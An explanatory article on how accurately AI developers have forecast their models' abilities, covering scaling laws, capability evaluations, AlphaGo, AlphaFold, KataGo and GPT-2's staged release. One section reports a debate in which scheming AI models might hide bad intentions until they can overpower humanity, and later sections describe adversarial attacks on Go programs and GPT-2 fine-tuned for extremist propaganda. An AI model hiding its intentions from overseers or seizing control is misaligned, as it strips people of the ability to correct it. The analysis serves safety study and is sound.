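# How well AI developers have anticipated what their own models could do

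## What counts as anticipating a model's abilities, and why the record matters

AI developers form expectations about what a model will be able to do before they finish it, and they use these expectations to decide how much to spend on training, which dangers to test for and whether to release the model to the public. Sometimes the expectations are right, but sometimes developers learn after release, often from users, that the model can do much more or much less than they expected. In modern AI, the record of correct and mistaken expectations runs from AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, to the models of 2026, which prove open conjectures and find unknown flaws in software.

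AI developers have to discover what their own models can do, and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, explains why in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He writes that although modern AI looks like ordinary software, with a separate technique for each ability, most of these techniques harness what comes out of a single, simpler and less interpretable process: training a program to predict a very large body of text.

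### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text (strictly, the next token, which is a word or a piece of one). In *Intuitions on language models*, Jason Wei (2024) gives the example of a sentence about what Dartmouth students like to do on weekends, with the last word missing. The model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and a good model gives "drink" and "study" far higher probabilities than "aardvark" or "zucchini". Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, called weights or parameters, so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text.

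The score for this is the loss. For a single word, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right word. The model's loss is the average over many words, preferably from text held back from training. A probability of one half gives a loss of −ln(0.5), or about 0.69, and one quarter gives about 1.39, so a lower loss is better. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, e raised to the power of the loss. It equals the number of equally likely words that would produce the same loss, which is 2 in the first example and 4 in the second.

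The result is a base model, which only continues text, but a user can write a task so that its natural continuation is the answer. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022) gives translation as an example. The developer then applies post-training, which may use human ratings of the model's answers or reinforcement learning, where the model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Even then, the model does not show everything it can do when first asked. Elicitation means drawing out more of its abilities through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts, further training or an agent program, which is software around the model that lets it take many steps and see the results.

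Developers can say in advance what a larger training run will do to the loss, because they have scaling laws. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to earlier runs, that gives the loss from the computation, data or model size. It usually has the form of a power law,

L(C) ≈ a · C^(−b),

where C is the computation and a and b are constants. On a graph with logarithmic scales this is a straight line. If b were 0.05, every tenfold increase in computation would take about 11% off the loss, wherever on the line one began. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compare size, data and length of training to the ingredients of a chemical reaction: too little of any one limits the gain from the others. The line also has an end somewhere, since no model can predict what is truly random in a text. Over several orders of magnitude, though, the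 measurements barely leave it.

### When a developer can form an expectation

Before training a model, a developer can draw on scaling laws and its experience with earlier models. It can train a few small models and extrapolate from their losses to predict the loss of a larger one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. To predict abilities, it relies mostly on analogy. For example, if the last model could write short programs, the developer might expect the next one to write longer ones.

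During training, a developer can compare the model's loss with the forecast and test unfinished versions on real tasks. These versions have had little or no post-training, so their abilities are a poor guide to what the finished model can do.

Most of the formal testing comes next, before release. According to a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers specify in advance which abilities would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use a biological weapon. The level at which an ability would pose such a risk is called a capability threshold. To see whether a model has reached a threshold, testers might ask novices to simulate the crucial steps, some with the model and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds. The developer usually publishes the results in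 a system card, which reports a model's tests and the company's judgment of its risks.

A test of this kind sets only a lower bound on what the model can do. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, on Anthropic's release of that model, says it would be no surprise if the British government's testers, who seem to have had only shallow access, missed dangerous abilities that users later found with far more time and newer elicitation techniques. The funder Open Philanthropy judged that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role that policy expected of them, even though "if-then" commitments (if a model can do X, the developer must do Y) depend on accurate evaluations.

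At release the developer forms one more expectation, about what people will do with the model. Laboratory tests say little about that.

### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

Ganguli and Hernandez's paper, written at Anthropic and published in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT, is the classic statement of the difficulty of anticipating a model's abilities. It argues that a model's overall loss is predictable but its specific abilities are not. Predictable loss attracts investment, since a company knows roughly what it will get for its money, but unpredictable abilities make the consequences of releasing the model hard to foresee.

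Their clearest example is addition. Versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. The results from the versions under 6 billion showed no trend to extrapolate. DeepMind's Gopher followed a similar pattern on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Every version under 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, where guessing among the four options would give 25%, and the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%.

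This can happen while the loss falls smoothly because the loss is an average over all text, and three-digit sums make up a tiny part of that text. A model can improve enormously at them without noticeably changing the average. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than the average of a season. The marking may also exaggerate the jump in skill because it counts only fully correct answers, though these are what a user needs. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right with probability p, and the digits are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p³. Values of 0.2, 0.43 and 0.93 for p then give just under 1%, 8% and 80%, so the underlying skill rises much more steadily than the score.

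Besides growing abruptly, an ability can go unnoticed in a finished model until someone asks for it, so a developer can keep being surprised by a model that hasn't changed. To show this, the same researchers had language models predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, a task the models had not been trained for and, in the researchers' view, should not be used for. The largest model was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a risk score built for this purpose, and its predictions showed a similar racial bias. The researchers concluded that a model's creators may be unaware of most of its abilities even after training it.

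Forecasting has improved since the 2022 statement. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) recounts that many readers took early reports of "emergent" abilities, absent in small models and suddenly present in large ones, as evidence that nobody could forecast them. Later work found that abilities track a model's loss more closely than its number of parameters, and often appear once the loss falls below a certain level. Other researchers gave small models extra training on a task, which shifts the point at which the ability appears, and fitted a law to that shift.

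Meanwhile post-training has grown, and the base model's loss does not measure its effect. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but not what reinforcement learning adds. The Japanese news site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), tabulates the examples from that post, with an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, so a developer ranking the four by loss alone would have put it first, but its score of 137 puts it third.

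The effect is not limited to one company. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov estimates that among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, ability at a fixed perplexity rises about half as fast as it does at the open frontier (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' closed models.

Outsiders are in an even worse position. At best they see how loss changes over time, and that trend can shift even when the scaling law still holds, because a company spends more or trains more efficiently. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted OpenAI's published figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity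 As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a comment on the same graph by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which points on its vertical axis. That claim is hard to check because companies rarely publish such data, but it summarizes the 2022 problem.

### One attempt or many

Yudkowsky has a particular reason to care. He and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book about artificial superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people. The companion page *Resources for Chapter 10* defines aligning such a system as getting useful work from it reliably and without catastrophe. The book argues that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test", a line that the critic Clara Collier highlights in a review quoted in *What the discontinuity is if not FOOM*.

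The argument is roughly that at some point a system will exist that could overpower humanity if it tried. People would survive an alignment failure before that point and could study it, but they might not survive one afterwards. Alignment methods therefore have to work the first time they are used on such a system, which differs from every system they were tested on in the most important respect, its ability to overpower humanity. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, compares this to launching a space probe. Engineers can fit the probe with an antenna to receive software updates, but they can't reach it to make repairs after launch.

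Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, defends gradual release in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. He thinks the book draws too sharp a line between "before" and "after", because abilities have so far grown very fast but continuously, and different skills pass the human level at different times. He therefore expects developers to see accidents of increasing size long before any could be fatal, and to have more than one chance to get it right. He finds it very unlikely that a long series of models, all in daily use and all still failing at other tasks, would always succeed at hiding bad intentions.

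In the comments, Yudkowsky replies that continuity does not remove the gap between conditions where people can learn from failures and conditions where "failure kills the observer". They still have to generalise from the first to the second. Another commenter makes the worry more precise. Suppose that every scheming model above ability X can hide reliably, and that a takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level Y. Researchers can then study schemers only below X, but their methods have to work all the way up to Y.

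Some of this dispute is a misunderstanding. Participants in the discussion under *Irretrievability* point out that Yudkowsky does not deny that people learn from weaker systems, and that several of his critics accept that there will be a first critical attempt. The two sides disagree about whether people will learn enough, which is a question of degree that analogies with space probes will not settle.

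Both positions depend partly on whether developers can tell beforehand what the next model will do. Barak describes a sequence of models in which developers learn something from each generation about the next. This requires them to predict roughly what a model's successor will add, or at least to find out before the successor is widely released. Barak hopes that researchers will have strong ways to "measure, monitor, and predict" the risks by the time society relies on these systems. On Yudkowsky and Soares's view, good forecasts would not be enough, because a developer could know that a system was able to overpower its makers without knowing whether it would. Bad forecasts would make things worse on their view, because a developer might make the one attempt without knowing that it had begun.

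### Reading the record

What a company expected is often harder to establish than what happened. Four kinds of evidence bear on it, in descending order of strength:

1. A number written down in advance. Nobody can adjust it later, so it can be plainly wrong. Its weakness is that developers have mostly written down numbers for loss, or for benchmark scores, and seldom for the abilities that people worry about.
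2. A judgment against a capability threshold. It has a date and a signature. It also comes late, after training, and it is only as good as the elicitation behind it.
3. A release decision that reveals a belief. A company that holds a model back presumably fears it, and one that puts a model out as a minor demonstration presumably expects little of it. But companies also decide on grounds of cost, rivalry and publicity.
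4. A recollection after the event. An engineer who says in an interview that the whole team was astonished may well be right. On its own this is weak evidence.

Three questions then apply to any case. The first is the direction of the error. An upward surprise is a model that proved more capable or more useful than its developer expected, and a downward surprise is one that fell short of expectations or had less of a feared or hoped-for effect. The second is when the error came to light, because a developer who finds an unexpected ability in testing can still withhold the model, whereas after release it may be too late. The third is who found the error. If users or outside researchers did, the developer's own tests had missed something.

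The record also overstates how often models exceed their developers' expectations. A model that does what its makers expected gives journalists nothing to write about, so surprises are over-represented. Companies also benefit from dramatic stories. Ganguli and colleagues list prestige among the motives for building large models, which can serve as advertisements and help with recruiting. A story about alarming, unforeseen power serves the same purposes, even when it is told as a warning. Disappointing results, however, can stay private. A company need not announce a model that it never releases, and Pachocki admits to hesitating over OpenAI's loss figures because they show competitors where the company stands.

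People who know how something turned out tend to remember half expecting it, or being more surprised than they were. Writers also regularly present outsiders' forecasts as the developer's. When a model beats the predictions of academics or professional forecasters, journalists write that it stunned the experts, though its developer may have expected the result for months. Benjamin Todd avoids this confusion in his October 2026 scoring of AI forecasts by treating company leaders as a separate group.

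## AlphaGo and AlphaFold

Go and protein folding make good first cases because DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, could measure its progress on each with a number. A Go program has a rating based on its wins and losses, and a program that predicts protein shapes gets a score in a contest held every two years. A developer can compare the numbers for successive versions and extrapolate.

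In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with roughly 35 and 80 in chess, so no computer can search all the continuations. It is also hard to tell who is ahead. A chess program had beaten the world champion in 1997, but in 2015 the best Go programs still played like strong amateurs.

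### How AlphaGo chose a move

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016), by AlphaGo's designers Silver, Huang and colleagues, describes two neural networks that reduce the program's search. A policy network suggests which moves to consider, and a value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the program need not play every line to the end.

The policy network learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong players on an internet server. On positions it had not seen, it predicted the human's move 57% of the time, up from a previous best of 44%. The team then used reinforcement learning to train a copy of this network, playing it against older versions of itself and strengthening the moves that led to wins, until it beat the original in more than 80% of games. The team next generated 30 million games by self-play and trained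 the value network to predict the winner from one position in each. They used only one position per game because neighbouring positions differ by a single stone and share a result, and an earlier value network trained on whole games had memorised them.

During a game, AlphaGo built a tree of possible continuations by repeating these steps many thousands of times for each move:

1. *Selection.* Starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest Q + u, then the best reply, and so on to the edge of the tree. Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through that move so far, and u is a bonus for moves that look promising but have had little attention.
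2. *Expansion.* At the edge, the program adds a new position, and the policy network gives each legal move there a prior probability P.
3. *Evaluation.* The value network estimates the result, v. A much faster and cruder policy also plays the game out to the end, which gives a result z. The program combines the two as V = (1 − λ)v + λz, with λ set to 0.5.
4. *Backup.* The program adds V to the average Q of every move on the path it followed.

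The bonus has the form

u = c · P · √(total visits to the position) / (1 + visits to this move),

where c is a constant. When the time is up, AlphaGo plays the move that it has visited most often.

AlphaGo's designers had to experiment to find out how its parts would work together. The version that gave equal weight to the value network and playouts won at least 95% of games against versions that used only one of them. More surprisingly, the policy network trained to imitate people worked better inside the search than a copy that had learned to beat it through reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues guess that this is because people consider a more varied set of good moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

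### Fan Hui and the rating

In an internal tournament, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it played Fan Hui, the European champion, and won the formal match 5–0. The two also played five informal games with less thinking time, and Fan won two of those.

DeepMind put the version of AlphaGo that played Fan, which ran on many machines at once, at 3140 on the Elo scale and Fan at 2908. On this scale a difference of d points gives the stronger player a winning chance of

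1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

which for 232 points is 79%. AlphaGo won eight of the ten games, which looks like an excellent forecast but is not one, because the team had included those ten games in the calculation of the ratings. (The program also had only five seconds a move in the tournament, and longer against Fan.)

"Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search" describes a program's win over a professional Go player as a feat people had thought was at least a decade away. According to the Future of Life Institute, most AI experts outside DeepMind held this view at the end of 2015.

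DeepMind's researchers had already been surprised, in private. David Silver, who led the research, recalls in the *David Silver* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast that the team once bet on whether a neural network with no search could beat a player of amateur dan rank, roughly the level of a strong club player. The network won. Silver had bet on it and still found the result "profoundly surprising". From then on, he says, he regarded a program at world champion level as inevitable, and DeepMind put more people on the project.

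### What each side expected in Seoul

DeepMind next challenged Lee Sedol of South Korea, the winner of 18 international titles, to a five-game match in March 2016 for a prize of a million dollars. To choose the date, DeepMind had to estimate when AlphaGo would surpass the best human players, based on how fast it was improving.

Over the winter the team improved both networks, the search and the hardware. The version that went to Seoul won more than half its games against the October version, even when giving it a handicap of three or four stones. This was a huge gain, but DeepMind cautioned that the ratings came from AlphaGo playing against itself. A program can learn to exploit the weaknesses of a similar program without improving as much against people. Chris Maddison, a member of the team, says in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match* that the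 team knew from the games against Fan how strong AlphaGo was in October. Internal tests since then gave the team confidence, but nobody could say how the new version compared with a player like Lee.

Professional Go players, who had only the October games to study, gave AlphaGo a 5 to 10% chance of winning each game. Even at 10%, and treating the games as independent, its chance of winning at least four out of five was about 1 in 2,200.

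Lee predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. According to CTV News, he argued that AlphaGo had not had enough time to improve since October, though he added that in a year or two the result would be very hard to guess. The day before the first game he was less sure, acknowledging in The Korea Times' *Lee Se-dol confident about beating AlphaGo* (2016) that the program could imitate human intuition a little and that he should be a little nervous. Lee may well have judged the October program correctly, but he underestimated how much it could improve in five months.

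AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth.

Silver says he had predicted this result. Just before the match, each team member held up fingers to show how many games they thought AlphaGo would win. The guesses varied widely, and Silver held up four. He chose four because in about one game in five AlphaGo developed what the team called a delusion, a misjudgment of part of the board that could last for tens of moves. AlphaGo seemed to play far better than any human except when it had a delusion, when it played far worse. If it had an 80% chance of winning each game, the most likely score was 4–1 (41%), followed by 5–0 (33%), and its chance of losing the match was 6%.

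This is a recollection from years later, however, and it seems to conflict with what DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wrote on Google's blog just after the match. He wrote that the 4–1 result came "to everyone's surprise, including ours". The wide spread of guesses may explain the difference, since many of the team must have been surprised. Hassabis also had good reason to be gracious to Lee. The arrangement of the match is better evidence than either statement, because DeepMind settled it before the result was known. It chose to play the strongest opponent it could find, on live television, at a time it had picked from its own measurements. It evidently thought it had a good chance, when most outside experts thought such a program was ten years off.

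### Two moves at 1 in 10,000

DeepMind could predict from the rating how often AlphaGo would win, but very little about how it would play. In the second game, AlphaGo's 37th move was a "shoulder hit" (a stone placed diagonally against an opponent's stone) on the fifth line from the edge. Players learn to make this move on the third or fourth line. Some professionals watching thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win the game. Hassabis put the chance that a human would have played it at 1 in 10,000.

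The search allowed a program that had learned from human games to make such a move. Maddison points out that the policy network only guides the search at the start, and that AlphaGo can override this human bias when it finds something better. The bonus for an unvisited move grows with the number of simulations. With the constant in the 2016 paper (c = 5), an unvisited move with a prior probability of 1 in 10,000 has a bonus of 0.05 after ten thousand simulations and 0.5 after a million, on a scale where a certain loss is −1 and a certain win is +1. The program therefore tries the move eventually, and returns to it if the results are good. So DeepMind had made unconventional play possible without being able to say what it would look like.

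In the fourth game, Lee played an unlikely move of his own, a wedge in the centre of the board at move 78. AlphaGo had also estimated the probability of this move at 1 in 10,000. It responded badly while still estimating its own chance of winning at about 70%. That estimate collapsed only at move 87, and AlphaGo then played a series of very poor moves.

If Silver's account is right, the team already knew about this type of error and roughly how often to expect it, but not which positions would cause it. Team members told NPR (2016) that they were not strong enough at Go to test AlphaGo's weaknesses themselves, so they had no good way of searching for those positions, whereas a world champion found one within four games.

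Two days later, the same limitation led the team to the opposite mistake. During the fifth game, AlphaGo kept predicting a win from a position that looked bad to them, and having seen one delusion, they became convinced that this was another. They realised only in the last few moves that AlphaGo's estimate had been correct. Silver concludes that designers should trust a system whose judgment has surpassed their own. That lesson seems too simple, because the same trust would have been misplaced in game four, and the designers could not tell the two situations apart at the time.

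### Removing the human games

AlphaGo first learned by imitating people. Silver describes this as a practical shortcut, and the team always meant to find out how well a program could play without it. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, started from random play and learned only from games against itself. After three days of training it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee, and after 40 days it was stronger than every earlier version.

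DeepMind had no trend from which to predict whether self-play alone would reach the level of its earlier systems, and Silver put the chance at about 50/50. The program far surpassed them. During training it rediscovered the standard corner sequences that human players had refined over centuries, and later replaced some of them with its own, which professionals now study. Human games had saved time at the start, but they turned out to be unnecessary, and Silver traces AlphaGo's errors partly to them.

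Self-play also seemed to eliminate the delusions. In Communications of the ACM's *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, Silver says the team had collected 100 positions that AlphaGo-type programs misjudged. AlphaZero, a more general successor that also plays chess and the Japanese game shogi, judged all 100 correctly without special training on them. Silver attributes this to learning by trial and error, in which a program loses games because of its mistakes and so can correct them.

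### The attacks on KataGo

A program can still make serious mistakes even after correcting itself in this way. One example is KataGo, a free and very strong Go program that also learns by self-play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. Its most successful method, the cyclic attack, gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo fails to detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones.

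The attacking program could beat KataGo even when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

Wang and colleagues list earlier known failures of Go programs, but those who rated these programs far above every human had not expected a person to beat them with a trick. A program's rating averages its results against the opponents it has met, which were mostly programs with a similar style. If neither side in self-play ever tries to form a large ring, misjudging one does not lose games, so training does not correct the error. Silver's test of 100 positions had the same limit, because it covered only errors that the team had already found. He mentions a mathematical guarantee that self-play leads to perfect play, but it assumes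 a program that can store a separate judgment for each of Go's roughly 10^170 positions.

KataGo's developers responded by adding games with cyclic attacks to its training. The follow-up, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), reports that a retrained attacker still won 65% of games against the December 2023 version, which had had this training. KataGo's developer added positions from that attack too, and the researchers trained another attacker, which built a larger, oblong ring. It won 56% of games against the May 2024 version when KataGo searched 65,536 positions a move. The training had helped, since the original attack had won more often against an undefended KataGo. But after more than a year of work, the developers had not removed one known flaw in a game with fixed rules. The researchers note that a human player handles these positions easily.

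### AlphaFold and the blind test

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape in a laboratory can take months or years, so biologists spent half a century trying to compute it from the sequence of amino acids. Since 1994 they have tested their programs in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out, or are about to, but have not published. Contestants receive only the sequences, so they cannot adjust their programs to fit the answers. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results.

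The main measure is the global distance test, or GDT, which runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one and calculate the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, about the size of an atom). The score is the average of the four percentages. Researchers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory result.

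DeepMind first entered in 2018, with AlphaFold, and won. On the hardest proteins, those with no known relative to model them on, its median score was a little under 60, well above the winners of earlier rounds but far from laboratory accuracy. That program predicted the distances between pairs of amino acids and then searched for a shape that fit them. For 2020 the team built a new program that predicted the three-dimensional structure directly. Its median score was above 90 across all the proteins and in the high 80s on the hardest.

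The organisers of CASP were astonished, and John Moult, who had helped to found it, said that in a sense the problem was solved. Some of them had first wondered whether DeepMind was cheating. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, therefore set a microbial protein whose structure nobody knew and which his own laboratory had been unable to solve for ten years. With AlphaFold's prediction, the laboratory solved the structure in about half an hour.

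DeepMind was much better placed to predict this. Its researchers could test each new version on proteins from earlier rounds, whose structures were by then public, and on recently solved proteins that they had kept out of the training data. As in Go, the people who could test the program themselves had a fair idea of its strength, while specialists who saw only the published results made forecasts that were wrong by years, as they later did about mathematics. The blind round still mattered to DeepMind, because results on old proteins could mislead the team if the new ones were of a different kind.

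The 2020 version of AlphaFold also estimates how accurate each part of a predicted structure is, and these estimates agree fairly well with later laboratory results. The team could therefore see which predictions were doubtful before the assessors had marked them. AlphaGo's developers had lacked an equally reliable estimate. AlphaGo calculated its chance of winning, but in game four the figure was 70% just after the move that lost the game.

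## GPT-2 and the misuse that did not come

In February 2019 OpenAI had to forecast what strangers would do with its new language model, GPT-2. This was harder than forecasting how well a program would perform, as DeepMind had to, because OpenAI couldn't use a rating or contest score to find the answer.

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a sentence or two in the same style for a page or more, and could attempt some tasks, such as translation, without specific training. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists four feared uses: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). OpenAI therefore withheld the full model, its training data and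 its training code, and released only a much smaller version.

The announcement described the model's ability fairly soberly. A good sample usually took a few tries. About half the samples were reasonable on subjects that were common in the training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but the model could do badly on technical subjects. It sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI was much vaguer about harm, and gave no probability or date for any of the four uses. Its decision to withhold the model is the best evidence of how seriously it took them, but OpenAI called that decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

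### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes and released them one at a time, which it called a staged release. The version with 124 million parameters came out in February 2019, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and, as Synced (2019) reported, the full 1.5 billion on 5 November. Larger versions wrote coherent text more reliably, so OpenAI could watch how people used one size before deciding whether to release the next. It also considered what others could already build, and in May it judged that many groups could train something like the 355-million version, so withholding it would achieve little.

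Meanwhile OpenAI shared the unreleased versions with four research institutions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) presents these partners' results along with OpenAI's own.

### Whether readers believed it

At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether people found GPT-2's news stories credible. In their first experiment they had the model continue a New York Times article and picked out the most readable results. Readers found the 355-million version's stories credible about 66% of the time. The two larger versions scored around 75%, statistically similar to the real article. (For one group of readers, OpenAI gave a wider gap, 72% for GPT-2 against 83% for the Times.)

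A propagandist who wanted thousands of articles could not select them by hand, so the researchers removed the human editor in the second experiment. Each of the three larger versions generated 300 stories from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program stripped out stray advertisements. For each version, 200 people read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, each from 1 to 4. The researchers added the three ratings and rescaled the sum to a range of 1 to 10. The averages were 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, from the smallest version to the largest. The highest average equals almost 3 out of 4 on each question.

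The difference between the two largest versions was not statistically significant, and OpenAI cited the small gap as a reason for releasing the largest. The largest model's best stories did somewhat better, with 19 perfect scores against 14. Many readers who noticed errors explained them away because the story seemed plausible. Some suspected fake news, but none suggested that the story had no human author.

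The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism studied propaganda by fine-tuning GPT-2, or training it further on a narrower set of texts, to produce white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist versions. Asked to complete a sentence about the greatest danger facing the world, each version used the vocabulary of its sources and mostly kept to their ideology, although the white supremacist one attacked Christianity for a few lines before returning to attacking Islam. An extremist group with some technical skill could therefore have automated part of its writing, but the experiment could not show that any group wanted to.

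### Whether a machine could detect it

OpenAI's simplest detector, which used the frequency of words and word pairs, identified text from the smallest version of GPT-2 with 88% accuracy and text from the largest with 74%. Guessing would give 50%. A detector built on RoBERTa, a separate language model, reached about 95% on the largest version.

OpenAI thought a working detection system might need to be right 99.9% of the time or more. If 1,000 of a million posts are machine-written, a detector that is right 95% of the time on both human and machine text will catch 950 of them. It will also flag about 50,000 posts written by people, so about 98% of the posts it flags will be human-written.

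Grover, an existing detector, missed most of the text from the Middlebury researchers' fine-tuned models but almost never labelled human writing as machine-generated. The researchers suggested that it could still help investigate a network of accounts, because if it flagged even 1 or 2% of the network's posts, an investigator would have good reason to be suspicious.

### Looking for misuse

OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues divide potential misusers into three tiers: people with little skill, programmers able to build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as those working for states.

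In the lower two tiers, OpenAI found little beyond discussion of misuse. That discussion followed the press coverage of GPT-2 in February and had declined by mid-May, and those taking part showed little technical understanding. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it reported that the threat from these tiers was less immediate than it had thought.

The monitoring would probably have missed the third tier, because a state's propaganda unit doesn't plan its work on a public forum. OpenAI acknowledged this, and also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

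### Students rebuild the model

OpenAI expected that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2 but did not know how soon they would. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, was the first to announce a public attempt at the full-size model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he estimates that he spent about 200 hours and €600–800 on it, on top of free computing from Google. He planned to publish the model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

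After talking to other researchers, Leahy kept his replica of GPT-2 private. It also turned out to be much weaker than he had believed. His *Addendum* reports a perplexity of 109 on LAMBADA, a language test on which GPT-2 scored 8.6 (lower is better), and he doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest official version. He had matched the hardware and the published design, but small differences in training had badly hurt the model's performance.

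Two master's students at Brown University had more success replicating GPT-2 in August. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with about $50,000 worth of computing and no previous experience in language modelling. The model's perplexities were similar to GPT-2's on most datasets, and they put its weights online. By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

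Anyone could therefore download a model of this kind more than two months before OpenAI released its own. This limited what the delay could achieve, but it also makes the lack of visible misuse that autumn a little more informative, because OpenAI's caution cannot fully explain it.

### Ability, harm and the decision to delay

OpenAI made three judgments in February 2019, and people who call the episode a false alarm tend to merge them.

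OpenAI's estimate of GPT-2's ability was about right. It had described a model that wrote convincingly on familiar subjects but often failed, and the Cornell experiments produced similar results.

OpenAI overestimated the harm from GPT-2, at least for the following nine months. It had reasoned correctly that language models lower the cost of producing deceptive text, but that cost may not have been what held propagandists and spammers back. They also need accounts, an audience and some reason for people to trust them. GPT-2 did not save them much writing either, since it was still hard to get consistently convincing messages from it without close human supervision. Someone who had to read every article and discard most of them might have been better off hiring a writer.

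The delay may still have been reasonable, because OpenAI chose it before it had any of this evidence. It could end the delay at any time but could never take back a released model. However, outside researchers had to wait for the full version, and some of them wanted it to build defences. OpenAI partly addressed this in May by publishing about 250,000 samples from each size of the model. The samples from larger versions were useful because detectors trained on them also worked on smaller versions, while the reverse often failed. The plan's main weakness was that it relied on other people not replicating the model. If the Brown students had started in February, most of the benefit would have disappeared by spring.

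### Hype or rehearsal

Jeremy Howard reports in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that academics in the field reacted largely negatively. They said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it only to attract media attention. The Next Web argued that an accurate headline would have announced an improved text generator, but journalists whom OpenAI had briefed in advance wrote about an AI too dangerous to release. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* lamented the end of the company's "love affair with open source".

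The critics' most practical argument was that people defending against misuse needed the model too. Gokaslan and Cohen considered large language models the best means of detecting text from similar models. OpenAI's tests did not support this, because RoBERTa, which is not designed to generate text, was a better detector than a GPT-2 model of equivalent size. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the complaint that GPT-2 was nothing special, since a model too weak to do harm would create little need for new defences.

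OpenAI defended the staged release of GPT-2 as practice for handling high-stakes research. Jack Clark, its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would one day need many historical examples of how to handle such research, and that somebody had to create them if none existed. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, which had also released a language model in stages, applauded the intention but doubted that the fanfare was warranted.

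AI companies lose the least by rehearsing a cautious release when the model is weak, and they did later face real cases. In 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at finding software flaws. But a public warning that comes to nothing makes the next one easier to dismiss. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the company's handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" relative to the system's apparent power. The company now prefers to release systems step by step and learn from their use.

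### The misuse that OpenAI found later

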